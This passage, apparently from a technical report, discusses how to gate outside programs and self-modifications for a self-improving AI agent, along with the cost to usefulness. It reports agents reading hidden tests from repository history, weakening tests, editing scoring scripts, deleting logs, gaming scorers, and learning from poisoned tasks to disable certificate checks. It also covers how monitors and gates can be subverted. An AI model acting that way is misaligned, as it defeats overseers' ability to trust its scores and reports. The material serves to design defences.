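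The summariser's author may be able to show that a different program caused the incident. To make an appeal possible, the gate should notify the author of the version it demoted and the reason, and keep the logs and reports needed to replay the incident. It may have to withhold details that would help an attacker avoid detection. Someone who didn't order the demotion should decide the appeal, and the summariser should stay suspended in the meantime.

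Appeals will also let some malicious programs back in. Suppose the gate has demoted 100 programs, 80 honest and 20 malicious, and all 100 appeal. The reviewer clears 90% of the honest programs and 10% of the malicious ones. The gate then readmits 72 honest programs and two malicious ones, so one in 37 readmitted programs is malicious, compared with about one in 940 newly admitted programs in the earlier vetting example. A program that wins its appeal should therefore start again with a small grant, although it can keep its record of clean runs.

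If the summariser did cause harm by accident and its author hasn't changed it, the harmful run should stay on its record. With one harmful run in $n$, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate $p$ comes from

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{4.74}{n}$$

The summariser would need about 4,740 runs in total to bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000, compared with about 3,000 for a program with no harmful runs. At one run an hour, that would take six and a half months instead of four. If the author fixes the fault, the gate should vet the new version and test it on the logs that caused the problem. The new version must then complete its own 3,000 clean runs.

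A readmitted program should also get a new caretaker. Miller's version lets the host turn the old switch back on, but doing so would restore every copy of the old access, including any that the summariser had given to other programs.

PORTICO has a similar rule that an agent can't reopen a temporary grant just by asking once the grant has ended. The agent needs a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval or the start of a new part of the task. The same rule would be useful for readmission, because the agent's request to bring back the summariser might be based on something the summariser told it.

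## Keeping the gate out of reach of the system's own changes

The gate is also software. If the company's agent maintains the code that contains the scanner, the list of grants and the promotion rule, the agent can change all of them, and so can anything that influences the agent. For example, the log summariser could report every week that the scanner crashes on large files, until the agent tries to fix the problem by making the scanner skip them.

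An outside program can also become part of the gate through an ordinary upgrade. The scanner has to unpack folders and parse code, and a stranger may have written a library that does this faster. Once the agent builds that library into the scanner, the stranger's code helps vet every later program, including the library's own next version.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the worst case in a 1984 lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". Suppose an attacker makes two changes to a compiler. The first makes it add a secret way in whenever it compiles the program that handles logins. The second makes it recognise its own source code and add both changes to the new compiler it produces. Once the altered compiler has been built, the attacker can delete both changes from the source. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong,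 but compiling it with the altered compiler will produce another altered compiler.

Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, quote Thompson's moral: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The same problem arises when a gate vets its own replacement. If the current scanner passes any file with a certain mark, it will also pass a new scanner that carries the mark and has the same flaw.

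David A. Wheeler later worked out a defence for compilers. You compile the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the same source again, and compare the output with the suspect compiler. If compilation is repeatable, the two should match exactly, and a difference may reveal a hidden change. The company could likewise build its scanner with tools that the agent has never touched. The comparison doesn't work for code that a language model writes anew each time, because the model rarely produces the same bytes twice.

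### A few poisoned tasks

Roesner and Kohno tried a similar attack on agents that improve themselves by practising on coding tasks. The attacker could supply the tasks but couldn't edit the agent or its model. Each of the five tasks asked for code to fetch data over HTTPS, the secure web protocol. Such code normally checks the server's certificate to make sure nobody is impersonating the server. All the test servers had certificates that failed this check, so an agent could pass a task only by switching the check off.

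After several rounds of self-improvement, the researchers gave each agent ten ordinary tasks, three times each, that didn't require switching off the check. They ran most combinations twice:

| Agent | Model | Unsafe solutions after poisoned tasks | After clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 of 30 | 0 and 0 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 | Not reported |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 of 30 | 0 and 0 |
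| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 of 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 of 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 of 30 | Not reported |

SICA and Hyperagents wrote the bad lesson into their standing instructions. The Darwin Gödel Machine put it in a tool, but only after the researchers changed one of the system's prompts, which an attacker couldn't have done. The original prompt was a request for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks, which happened to protect the system.

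In SICA, three language-model judges review each change, and they let the rule through. In one run the agent called the rule a "security anti-pattern" and proposed softening it, but the judges only asked for simpler wording and the rule survived. Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer told to veto security problems. In the first round the reviewer approved the change, partly because the agent would otherwise fail its tests, and half of the solutions to ordinary tasks were unsafe. In the next round the reviewer objected, and all the solutions were safe.

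The rule was also hard to remove. The researchers took one poisoned version of each agent and continued its self-improvement with other tasks:

| Later practice tasks | Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean versions of the same tasks | 28 of 30 unsafe | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| A general security benchmark, plus one certificate task | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
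| Tasks designed to penalise this flaw | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Only Hyperagents deleted the rule completely. The tasks that worked best required knowing what the poison was, which a company that discovers an attack late may not know.

These agents weakened the code they wrote for users, not their own gates. But a gate may use HTTPS to download programs and lists of revoked signers. If a poisoned agent rewrote the gate's download code, it could switch off the certificate check there too.

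A skill can have a similar lasting effect. In *EVOMAL* (2026), a coding agent reads a skill planted by an attacker and imitates it, writing and running malicious skills of its own. The attack worked on six models, and the skills the agent wrote remained after the planted one was gone. The gate therefore has to vet the agent's own code as well as code from outside, and record which outside material the agent had read.

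### The Gödel machine

One answer is to accept a change only with a proof that it is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical system that works this way. It starts with a program for its task, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms describing its hardware, its own code and its environment. It also has a utility function, such as the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life at time $T$:

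$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

The machine searches for a new version of its code and a proof that switching now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone, and it switches when it finds both. Leaving the code alone includes continuing to search, so the proof must also show that waiting for a better change isn't worthwhile.

The new version can replace anything, including the proof searcher, so no part of the gate is off limits. The gate's safety therefore depends on the utility function. If that function rewards fast log summaries but doesn't penalize stolen credentials, there may be a valid proof that removing the scanner is an improvement.

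Such proofs are also rarely available. To admit the log summariser, the machine would have to prove that the summariser will increase its total future reward. That reward depends on logs that don't exist yet and on how a language model will react to the summaries. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a testing tool that helps an agent in one setup and confuses it in another. They conclude that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice.

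Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove. Unlimited computing power wouldn't remove this restriction, because Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of this kind that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A gate could instead require proof of a narrower claim, as proof-carrying code does, such as a proof that a change doesn't modify the gate's own files.

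### Löb's obstacle

Proof runs into another problem when the change replaces the system that does the proving. Suppose the gate reasons in a formal system $T$ and wants to hand over to a successor that will admit a program whenever $T$ proves it safe. Before handing over, the gate would like to prove that the successor's proofs are reliable. If $\Box\varphi$ means "$T$ proves $\varphi$", it needs to prove, for every program $p$,

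$$\Box\,\text{safe}(p) \rightarrow \text{safe}(p)$$

In 1955 the mathematician Martin Löb proved that $T$ can prove $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ only if it can already prove $\varphi$. A gate that could prove the line above for every program could therefore prove that every program is safe, including the malicious ones.

The proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that refers to itself and amounts to "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". Suppose $T$ can prove $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$.

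1. If $T$ proves $\psi$, then $T$ can also verify that it has done so. Combining this with the content of $\psi$, it proves $\varphi$. $T$ can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi$.
2. Together with $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, this gives $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$.
3. That is exactly what $\psi$ says, so $T$ has now proved $\psi$.
4. Since $T$ has proved $\psi$, it can prove $\Box\psi$, and step 2 then gives $\varphi$.

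Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 how this obstructs an agent that wants to build successors it can trust. One way around it is to let each version reason in a stronger system than its successor, since a stronger system can prove a weaker one reliable. But each handover uses up some strength, and a finite supply eventually runs out. Another way is to accept high confidence instead of proof.

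The gate can avoid the problem by never replacing its proof checker, no matter how the successor finds its proofs. The company still has to trust that checker, but it can base that trust on human inspection and long use.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proofs with tests. An agent reads records of its attempts at coding tasks, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. The new version then takes the tests. If it can still edit code, it goes into an archive, and later rounds can build on it even if its score has fallen. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20%.

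Tests let the system accept useful changes even when nobody can prove they are useful, but tests cover only what they measure. In the poisoned-task experiments, the agents that learned the harmful rule mostly got perfect scores on the tasks they learned it from.

An agent can also raise its score by reading or tampering with the tests. In early trials with Hyperagents, Roesner and Kohno noticed Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovering hidden tests and reference answers from its code repository's history. The Darwin Gödel Machine had the same leak. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites audits in which agents weakened tests or edited scoring scripts they had permission to change. Other audits found that commercial coding agents could delete their own logs.

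Shah and Kathrotia conclude that a self-modifying harness must never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs. The Darwin Gödel Machine partly follows this rule. Its agents can't change the archive or the method for choosing which version to build on, and they run in sandboxes with time limits. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part that can halt the rest of the system and that the system can't modify. But they also leave open the possibility of letting a future version change how it selects agents.

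### The Infinity Machine

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent with a stricter division. The agent may change its "genome", which includes its prompts, tools and skills, but not its "kernel", which holds the gate, the scorers, the budget and the archive of versions. Anything that would let the agent change its own grade belongs in the kernel.

A change to the genome goes through several checks:

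1. It may alter at most 12 files, all of them in the genome, and every kernel file must stay identical.
2. The kernel scores the new version on one set of tasks that the system uses for improvement and another that it keeps back. Neither score may fall by more than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. The new version may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run as the current one.
4. If the gain is larger than 0.3, the kernel holds the change for a person to review, because such a jump may mean that the agent has found a flaw in the scorer.

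The agents run in sandboxes that don't contain the kernel's code, the scorers, the hidden test data or any credentials, so they can't change their grades by editing a file.

If the gate compares each new version only with the current one, the system can drift. Ten changes in a row could each lose 0.03 and pass, for a total loss of 0.3. Ten changes that each raised the cost by half would make the system about 58 times as expensive ($1.5^{10} \approx 57.7$). The gate could prevent this by also comparing every new version with the original.

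Isolation can't correct a bad scorer either. Agents could exploit two of Ganesan's verifiers for a full round of proposals before he fixed them, and they gamed lenient scorers four times in all. In one case, an agent was asked to build the smallest possible neural network that adds two numbers. It got the parameter count down to one by rewriting four other parameters as constants in the code. The agents openly described the trick when asked about risks for the reviewer, and Ganesan notes that reading their notebooks is a low-effort way to catch such cases.

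An agent made a worse error when it wrote the scorer for a task to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible. The record was 180. The agent entered the scoring range backwards, so a poor solution with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.364. The kernel's validation, a second agent's audit and an independent check all missed the error. They tested whether the scorer accepted valid solutions, but not whether it gave better ones higher scores.

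The self-improvement gate has had little testing. It has evaluated one change that the system derived from its own experience, and rejected it. The change raised one score from 0.927 to 0.944 but cost 2.02 times as much.

The limits also need to be in code. In an experiment by Shah and Kathrotia, an agent stopped without checking its work on 3 of 20 programming tasks. After the system added a written rule against this, the agent did it on 6. The number fell to zero after several changes, including code that blocked the agent from finishing without a test.

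### Access that can't grow

A self-improving system may also start other agents. L3M does not give a new agent more access than the agent that started it has, and no agent can add to its own grant. Eisenach and colleagues proved both properties. They also proved that every descendant's access stays within the first agent's grant, apart from some access to its ancestors' work branches and mailboxes.

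The theorem stops in several places:

- It doesn't cover a person who later gives an agent more access.
- An agent's access may exceed its immediate parent's, because a grandparent can grant access directly and L3M checks that grant only against the grandparent's.
- It assumes that agents can't write to the record of grants. An agent with L3M's "wild" permission has an unrestricted command line and could edit the record, with only a review standing in the way.

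The theorem is also part of L3M's source code. The compiler rejects any change that breaks the theorem, but it might accept one that weakens what the theorem states. Eisenach and colleagues therefore say that if agents work on L3M itself, someone else must control the theorems and tests.

Limiting each new agent separately isn't enough if one agent can produce several. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend 100 units. It produces two improved versions, and each inherits the limit of 100, so together they can spend 200. The two versions can also combine permissions that are dangerous only together.

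In their design, a ledger outside the agents' reach divides the old agent's access among its successors. If the original budget is $B$ and the agent has already spent $s$, the successors' budgets $b_i$ must satisfy

$$\sum_i b_i \le B - s$$

With $B = 100$ and $s = 30$, two successors share 70. The ledger cuts off the old agent in the same step that activates the new ones, so a crash can't leave the old and new agents running at the same time.

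The same ledger matters when a company restores an old version, because a backup from before the log summariser's demotion might contain its old grant. Zhu and Wang treat a restored version as a new agent that needs new permission, so restoring the code doesn't bring back spent budgets or revoked access. Their proofs assume that the ledger is complete and that every protected action passes through a checkpoint.

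### A stranger's improved scanner

Suppose a stranger publishes a scanner that supposedly catches more malicious skills than the company's own. The agent finds it and wants to use it. The company can divide the decision so that nobody controls all of it:

| Job | Who does it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The stranger, the agent or an employee | Can't choose the tests or install the scanner |
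| Test | A separate service with hidden test programs | Can't change the scanner or approve it |
| Approve | An employee who didn't propose it | Approves one exact set of files |
| Install | A small program that the agent can't edit | Installs only the approved files |

The existing gate first vets the new scanner like any other outside program. It then lets the scanner read one folder at a time and return "pass", "reject" or "unsure". The scanner gets no network access and can't write to the list of admitted programs.

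The testing service runs both scanners on programs already known to be malicious or harmless. Suppose the old scanner catches 90 of 100 malicious programs and the new one catches 95. This is good evidence about how the scanners handle ordinary attacks. But if the stranger built the new scanner to pass any file containing eight secret bytes, the test would almost certainly miss this, because there are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible values and none of the test programs is likely to contain the right one.

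The company should therefore add the new scanner without removing the old one, and admit a program only if both pass it. If $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ are the sets of programs that each scanner passes, then

$$A_{\text{old}} \cap A_{\text{new}} \subseteq A_{\text{old}}$$

so the new scanner can't admit anything that the old one would have rejected. Suppose the stranger later submits 20 malicious programs containing the secret bytes. If the new scanner had replaced the old one, all 20 would get in. With both in place, the old scanner would still catch about 18.

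The new scanner can still reject honest programs, perhaps those of its author's rivals, so someone should check a sample of the programs that only the new scanner rejects. The company can retire the old scanner once it has another scanner from an unrelated source.

As with other outside programs, approval should apply only to exact versions of the scanner, its libraries and any model it uses. L3M has a similar procedure for files of build commands. Only a person can approve such a file, and the approval also covers the scripts it runs.

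The employee should also check that the evidence is independent. In Zhu and Wang's design, a new version can't vouch for itself through several reviewers that it controls under different names. If the agent starts two helper agents and both recommend the scanner, the company still has only the agent's opinion.

The installer keeps a copy of the old gate and records which version admitted each program. If the new scanner turns out to be faulty, the company can find and recheck the programs the scanner helped admit.

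### Rules learned from attacks

Some gates write new rules after each attack, and an attacker can exploit this. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studies a defence that correctly identifies an attack but learns a rule so broad that it also blocks legitimate actions. For example, if a visitor hides an instruction in a web server's logs, the gate might learn to reject every program that reads logs. The testing service should therefore try each proposed rule on legitimate programs as well as malicious ones.

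Stricter rules can also leave old approvals out of date. Shah and Kathrotia warn that an archived version of an agent may keep a high score earned under weaker safety rules, and later rounds may build on that version. After a rule is tightened, the gate should retest archived versions before using them and recheck installed programs.

### Can a fixed gate keep up?

The agent may eventually write code that the scanner can't analyse and its reviewers can't follow. Whether the gate still works then depends on how much each part of it relies on understanding the code.

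One proposal for policing groups of self-improving AIs separates a mechanical gateway from the monitors that inspect each AI. The gateway gives programs limited time on the computers it controls, under rules the group has agreed on. It checks signatures and hashes, which doesn't require much intelligence. Each AI's monitor then has the harder job of reading the AI's inner workings and checking that they meet the group's standards.

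Each monitor has a fixed computing budget and a fixed term, and a more capable monitor replaces it before the term ends. Everyone in the group, including the AI under observation, can inspect the new monitor's code and must sign it before the gateway will run it. An AI that makes changes its monitor can't understand loses its good standing.

The company's version of the gateway would be the code that checks hashes, grants and leases. Its rules don't go out of date as the agent becomes smarter, but a smarter agent may be better at finding bugs in the code, so the code should be small and people should be able to repair it. A proof checker can also stay unchanged. The scanner and the language-model reviewers are more like monitors and need regular replacement.

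How often depends on how fast the agent improves. Suppose the amount of code it writes each day doubles every 90 days, and each new monitor can review exactly what the agent writes on the day the monitor starts. After $Y$ days, the agent writes $2^{Y/90}$ times as much as the monitor can review:

| Monitor replaced every | Agent's output at the end of the term, compared with what the monitor can review |
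|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.3 times |
| 90 days | 2 times |
| 365 days | 17 times |

Volume is only part of the problem, since the code may also become harder to understand.

Someone also has to write the new monitors. If only the agent can write them, the company has the same problem as with Thompson's compiler, because a flawed agent could pass its flaws to the monitor that judges it. The proposal relies on other AIs of similar ability to inspect the new monitor. A company with one agent could use models from other developers, but models trained on similar data may miss the same flaws.

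Regular replacement doesn't help with a sudden jump either. In the proposal's example, an AI makes a discovery and becomes a thousand times more efficient in a single rewrite. Its monitor couldn't keep up, so the gateway has to control something the AI can't do without, such as its computers.

With that control, the gateway can block any change the monitor can't interpret, and the agent keeps running its last approved version. A fixed gateway can stay safe with a much more capable system, provided its own code is sound and it can actually block changes. But the system can improve only as fast as the monitor can check its changes. If the monitor can review 1,000 lines a day and the agent writes 17,000, the other 16,000 have to wait.

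## What the gate costs in usefulness

How strict the gate should be depends on how much outside programs help and how much of that help each restriction removes. Researchers have measured both, though mostly for skills and mostly on test tasks.

### What outside programs are worth

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, office work and natural science. Each task ran in its own container, and a fixed script checked whether the agent passed. The agents tried every task three times without skills and three times with a few relevant skills that people had chosen. A skill could explain how to do a kind of task but couldn't contain the answer to a particular one.

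Across 18 pairings of a model with a harness, the skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. Every pairing improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. Jiang and colleagues cite a gain of 16.2 points from an earlier version of the benchmark. The tasks also changed between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) explains, so the small rise isn't a trend.

Skills helped most where models lacked specialist knowledge. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering. In one task, agents had to use river records to identify places at risk of flooding. Without skills, they improvised a statistical method and passed 1.9% of the time. A skill that named the US Geological Survey's standard method raised the pass rate to 68.5%. But skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because they prescribed an elaborate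 method when a simple one would have worked.

A self-improving system could avoid outside code by writing all its own skills. In the earlier version of SkillsBench, this lowered pass rates by 1.3 points compared with no skills. In the current version, Li and colleagues tested it on three pairings, and pass rates fell by 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points. In a sample of the runs they read, agents often never opened the skills they had been given. Some of the skills were also wrong. One, for measuring vital signs from radar data, included a script whose checks were too loose to catch its own implausible results.

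Those agents had to write their skills before doing the task. Agents that write skills from finished work do better. Liu and colleagues, who built SkillsVote, compared a library of 10,000 selected public skills with one that their system had written from records of past tasks. Both were tested on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for agents working at a computer's command line:

| Model | No skills | Selected public skills | Skills from past tasks |
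|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.1% | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 51.7% | 55.7% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 78.1% | 81.2% |

The home-made library had an advantage because the past tasks behind it came from a related benchmark. Even so, the strongest model did slightly worse with strangers' skills than with none. The company's agent may therefore gain more from strangers' skills in fields where it has no experience than in the software maintenance it does every day.

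### Finding a useful program in a large registry

People chose the skills in SkillsBench, and those skills averaged 10.1 on Li and colleagues' 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills. In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that results with hand-picked skills are an upper bound, since a working agent has to recognise the right skill among many. They have designed a benchmark to measure the difference but haven't yet published results.

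Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, removed the help in steps. They used 84 of the SkillsBench tasks and a library of about 34,000 public skills. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse at every step:

| Skills available to the agent | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Hand-picked skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| Hand-picked skills, which the agent could load or ignore | 51.2% |
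| Hand-picked skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% |
| Whatever the agent found in the library, with the hand-picked skills included | 40.1% |
| Whatever the agent found in the library, without the hand-picked skills | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

The last step before "none" most closely matches the situation of a company whose agent searches a public registry for itself, and the gain there was only 3 points. Two weaker models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse with the skills they found than with no skills.

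A skill's topic is a poor guide to its usefulness. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same skills with nine pairings of model and harness. On 37% of the tasks, the skills helped some pairings and hurt others. The study also compared alternative public skills for the same task, and in 23% of the comparisons a lower-ranked skill beat the one search ranked most relevant. Ranking the skills by whether they supported the task's specific operations raised the top-ranked skill's pass rate by 4 to 6 points.

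Before the company accepts any risk from a stranger's log summariser, it should check that the summariser helps the company's own agent with the company's own logs. If it doesn't help, giving it even a small amount of access isn't worth the risk.

### How much an agent can do with low-risk tools

Restrictions on the agent itself can reduce usefulness much more than a missing skill does. Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 tasks from a newer version of Terminal-Bench, with three attempts at each. Every test used Claude Opus 5 with the same time limit. For comparison, they ran Claude Code with all its permission checks switched off.

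In the most restricted version of L3M, the agent had no shell. It could use only tools whose effects L3M could undo or whose reach a token had already limited. In other versions it had a shell, with or without a second model reviewing each shell command. The calls and minutes below are averages for successful attempts:

| Harness and tools | Tasks solved at least once | Model calls | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
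| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% | 53.0 | 24.6 |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 25.4 |
| L3M with a shell, reviewed, unresolved disputes approved | 40.5% | 100.9 | 30.4 |
| L3M with a shell, reviewed, unresolved disputes rejected | 43.2% | 107.3 | 28.1 |
| L3M, low-risk tools only | 27.0% | 53.3 | 21.6 |
| L3M, low-risk tools only, no programs written by the agent | 24.3% | 41.5 | 24.5 |

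Taking away the shell reduced the share of tasks solved from 41.7% to 27.0%. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that low-risk tools can do about two thirds of what the shell can. Successful individual attempts fell by nearly half, from 34 to 18. The share of tasks solved fell less sharply because an agent that has three tries can make up for some of the lost reliability.

Letting the agent write its own programs added 2.7 points, which is one task out of 37. That difference is too small to show whether the programs helped.

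The fairest measure of how much restriction reduces usefulness is the gap between L3M with and without a shell. The gap between Claude Code and L3M with a shell is larger, but it is weak evidence of the effect of security, because L3M is a first version not yet tuned for performance and only Claude Code's shell could reach the network.

### What review by a model costs

L3M's review is a short exchange between two models, an agent and a reviewer. The reviewer reads a command and the agent's reason for it, then labels it safe or unsafe. The agent can go ahead with a safe command, withdraw it, or switch to another tool. For example, if the agent proposes a shell command to search files, the reviewer may suggest L3M's own search tool, which needs no review. The agent can also defend a command the reviewer has labeled unsafe. L3M asks a person only if the two models still disagree.

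The reviewer eventually judged about 90% of shell commands safe. The agent switched to a low-risk tool in about 6% of cases and withdrew the command in another 2%. The remaining disagreements, 2.4% of reviewed commands, were left for a person to settle. Since shell commands made up a quarter of all tool calls, a person would have had to decide on about 6 calls in every 1,000.

Review had no clear effect on how many tasks the agent solved, but each reviewed command needed about 2.6 more model calls and typically took 8.6 seconds longer. Over a whole attempt, this came to roughly 85% more model calls and 50% more text for the models to process, though some of that went to a cheaper model. The tests contained no attacks, so they don't show how much protection review provides.

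Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern with SkillGuard, which also uses a second agent to examine shell commands. It increased the amount of text processed by 24.7% on average. Codex CLI's average run went from 190 seconds to 365, partly because it tried new plans after a refusal. Claude Code's average fell from 338 seconds to 193, because it tended to stop once SkillGuard blocked something. These runs included attacks, so some of the time saved would have been spent carrying them out.

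### The running cost of sandboxes

Sandboxes that don't use a model add much less overhead. In *Not So Fast* (2019), Abhinav Jangda, Bobby Powers and colleagues found that standard test programs compiled to WebAssembly ran on average 45% slower in Firefox and 55% slower in Chrome than ordinary code. Virtual machines used to be slow to start, but *Firecracker* (2020), by Alexandru Agache, Marc Brooker and colleagues at Amazon, describes one that starts in about an eighth of a second and adds less than five megabytes of memory.

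Sandboxing slows some operations far more than the average. *The True Cost of Containing* (2019), by Ethan Young, Pengfei Zhu and colleagues, measured gVisor, a Google sandbox that handles requests a program would otherwise make to the operating system. Simple requests took at least 2.2 times as long as usual, but opening a file stored outside the sandbox took 216 times as long. Google has since changed how gVisor handles files. Such a delay would noticeably slow a log summariser that opens thousands of small files, but not one that reads a single large file.

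For most agents these delays are minor. If the summariser normally takes 10 seconds, a 55% slowdown adds 5.5 seconds to a job that may last 20 minutes. Getting a program to run in the sandbox at all is often the bigger problem, because it may rely on a library or system feature that the sandbox lacks.

### People who approve without reading

Asking a person is the most burdensome check, and it becomes less effective with use. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but someone who has approved the last fifty requests has little reason to expect a problem with the next one.

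Phones provide better evidence. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt, Elizabeth Ha and colleagues watched people install apps at a time when Android listed an app's permissions before installation. Only 17% paid attention to the list, and 3% of those surveyed could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant.

Skills could produce many permission requests. Pan and colleagues classed just over half of the permissions that real skills need as "dangerous", the level at which SkillGuard normally prompts the user.

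A sandbox can remove most of the requests, because nobody needs to approve an action that can't do any harm. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut requests by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. If the company's agent made 100 requests a day and an employee spent a minute on each, the work would fall from 100 minutes to 16, and the employee would be far more likely to keep reading the requests.

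The gate should therefore prompt a person only for decisions that a person can make better than a rule can. For example, "Let the summariser read the payment service's logs?" is much easier to answer than "Allow this command?" when the command is long and unfamiliar.

### Honest programs that the gate refuses

When a scanner wrongly rejects a legitimate program, the company loses whatever the program would have contributed. That may be almost nothing if four other log summarisers do the same job, but it may be a lot if the program is the only one that reads an unusual log format.

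The company rarely finds out whether a program it rejected was harmful or useful. Whoever runs the gate will get blamed if a harmful program gets in and causes an incident, but not if a useful one is kept out, because nobody sees what it would have contributed. Gates therefore tend to become too strict. The company can correct for this by running a random sample of rejected programs in a sandbox on old logs. If many turn out to be harmless and useful, it should relax the rules or pay for more human review.

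### Security fixes that arrive late

A waiting period delays security fixes as well as harmful updates. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a serious flaw called Log4Shell in Log4j, a logging library that a large share of Java programs used. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a certain line of text. Attacks were widespread within days. The developers released a fix, then two more within about a week as people found further problems. A system whose gate imposed a two-week wait, restarted for each new version, would have kept the flawed library until the end of the month.

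The gate can shorten the wait for an update that fixes a publicly documented flaw. But attackers can also describe a malicious update as an urgent fix, so someone should compare the old and new code before the gate shortens the wait. If nobody can do so quickly, the gate can suspend the old version until the new one is ready.

Giving outside code minimal access makes the delay much less dangerous. The usual Log4Shell attack made the server fetch code from the attacker's machine, so it would have failed against a logging program with no network access.

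### Newcomers without a record

A cautious gate only gives access to programs with a track record, which a new program can't build without access. Trial runs and small grants of access let it start building one, but someone has to supply the resources for them.

Suppose the company's current summariser is worth 30 a month. Testing a newcomer costs 10 in staff time, and one newcomer in ten would be worth 50. If the company expects to use the winner for a year, the average gain from a test is

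$$0.1 \times (50 - 30) \times 12 = 24$$

and the test is worthwhile. If the company expects to replace the summariser again after four months, the gain is only 8, and the company won't bother. Ten such companies could together gain 80 from one test if they shared the result, yet none of them would pay for it alone. They would all keep using the old summariser.

A registry could run the tests for everyone. Cheaper tests would also help. If an automatic run on old logs brought the cost down to 5, each company would have a reason to run the tests itself. Without a registry or cheaper tests, the programs that already have records keep attracting users, even after someone has written a better one.

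### Choosing between a narrow grant and a wide one

All these costs have to be compared with the harm that the gate prevents. Suppose a narrow grant lets the summariser provide a benefit of 30, and a malicious summariser could use it to cause a loss of 200. A wide grant raises the benefit to 40 and the possible loss to 10,000. If a share $p$ of admitted programs is malicious, and every malicious program causes the full loss, the average net values are

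$$V_{\text{narrow}} = 30 - 200p \qquad V_{\text{wide}} = 40 - 10{,}000p$$

| Malicious share of admitted programs | Narrow grant | Wide grant |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 | −60 |
| 0.1% | 29.8 | 30 |

The wide grant is better only if $p$ is below $10/9{,}800$, or about 0.102%. Better vetting can bring $p$ below that level, but it also turns away more honest programs. The earlier vetting example had 10,000 programs on offer, 1% of them malicious. With the same scanners, the total net values are:

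| Vetting | Malicious share of admitted programs | All narrow grants | All wide grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 280,000 | −600,000 |
| One scanner | 0.106% | 280,450 | 276,600 |
| Two scanners, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.060% | 274,165 | 312,020 |
| Two scanners, independent errors | 0.011% | 267,880 | 347,440 |

With wide grants, the second scanner is well worth having. With narrow grants it makes things worse, because the harm it prevents is smaller than the value of the honest programs it rejects. Even the first scanner does barely more good than harm there. The table somewhat overstates the loss from rejections, since it counts every honest program at its full value even if others do the same job. But it still suggests that the gate should check programs quickly when their grants are narrow and thoroughly when they are wide.

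The narrow grant also depends much less on a good estimate of $p$. It remains worthwhile until 15% of admitted programs are malicious, while the wide grant becomes a net loss at 0.4%. To be reasonably sure that $p$ was below 0.102%, the company would need to examine about 2,900 admitted programs and find none malicious. Few companies could do this, and $p$ might change as soon as attackers took an interest in the registry.

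### Losses the company can't recover from

At $p$ = 0.1%, the wide grant has the higher average, 30 against 29.8. If the company gives wide grants to 100 programs, it gains 20 more on average than it would with narrow grants. But, as in the earlier vetting example, there is about a 9.5% chance that at least one of the 100 is malicious. If a loss of 10,000 would close the company, that is also its risk of closing. If it adds another 100 programs on the same terms every year, its chance of surviving ten years is about 37%.

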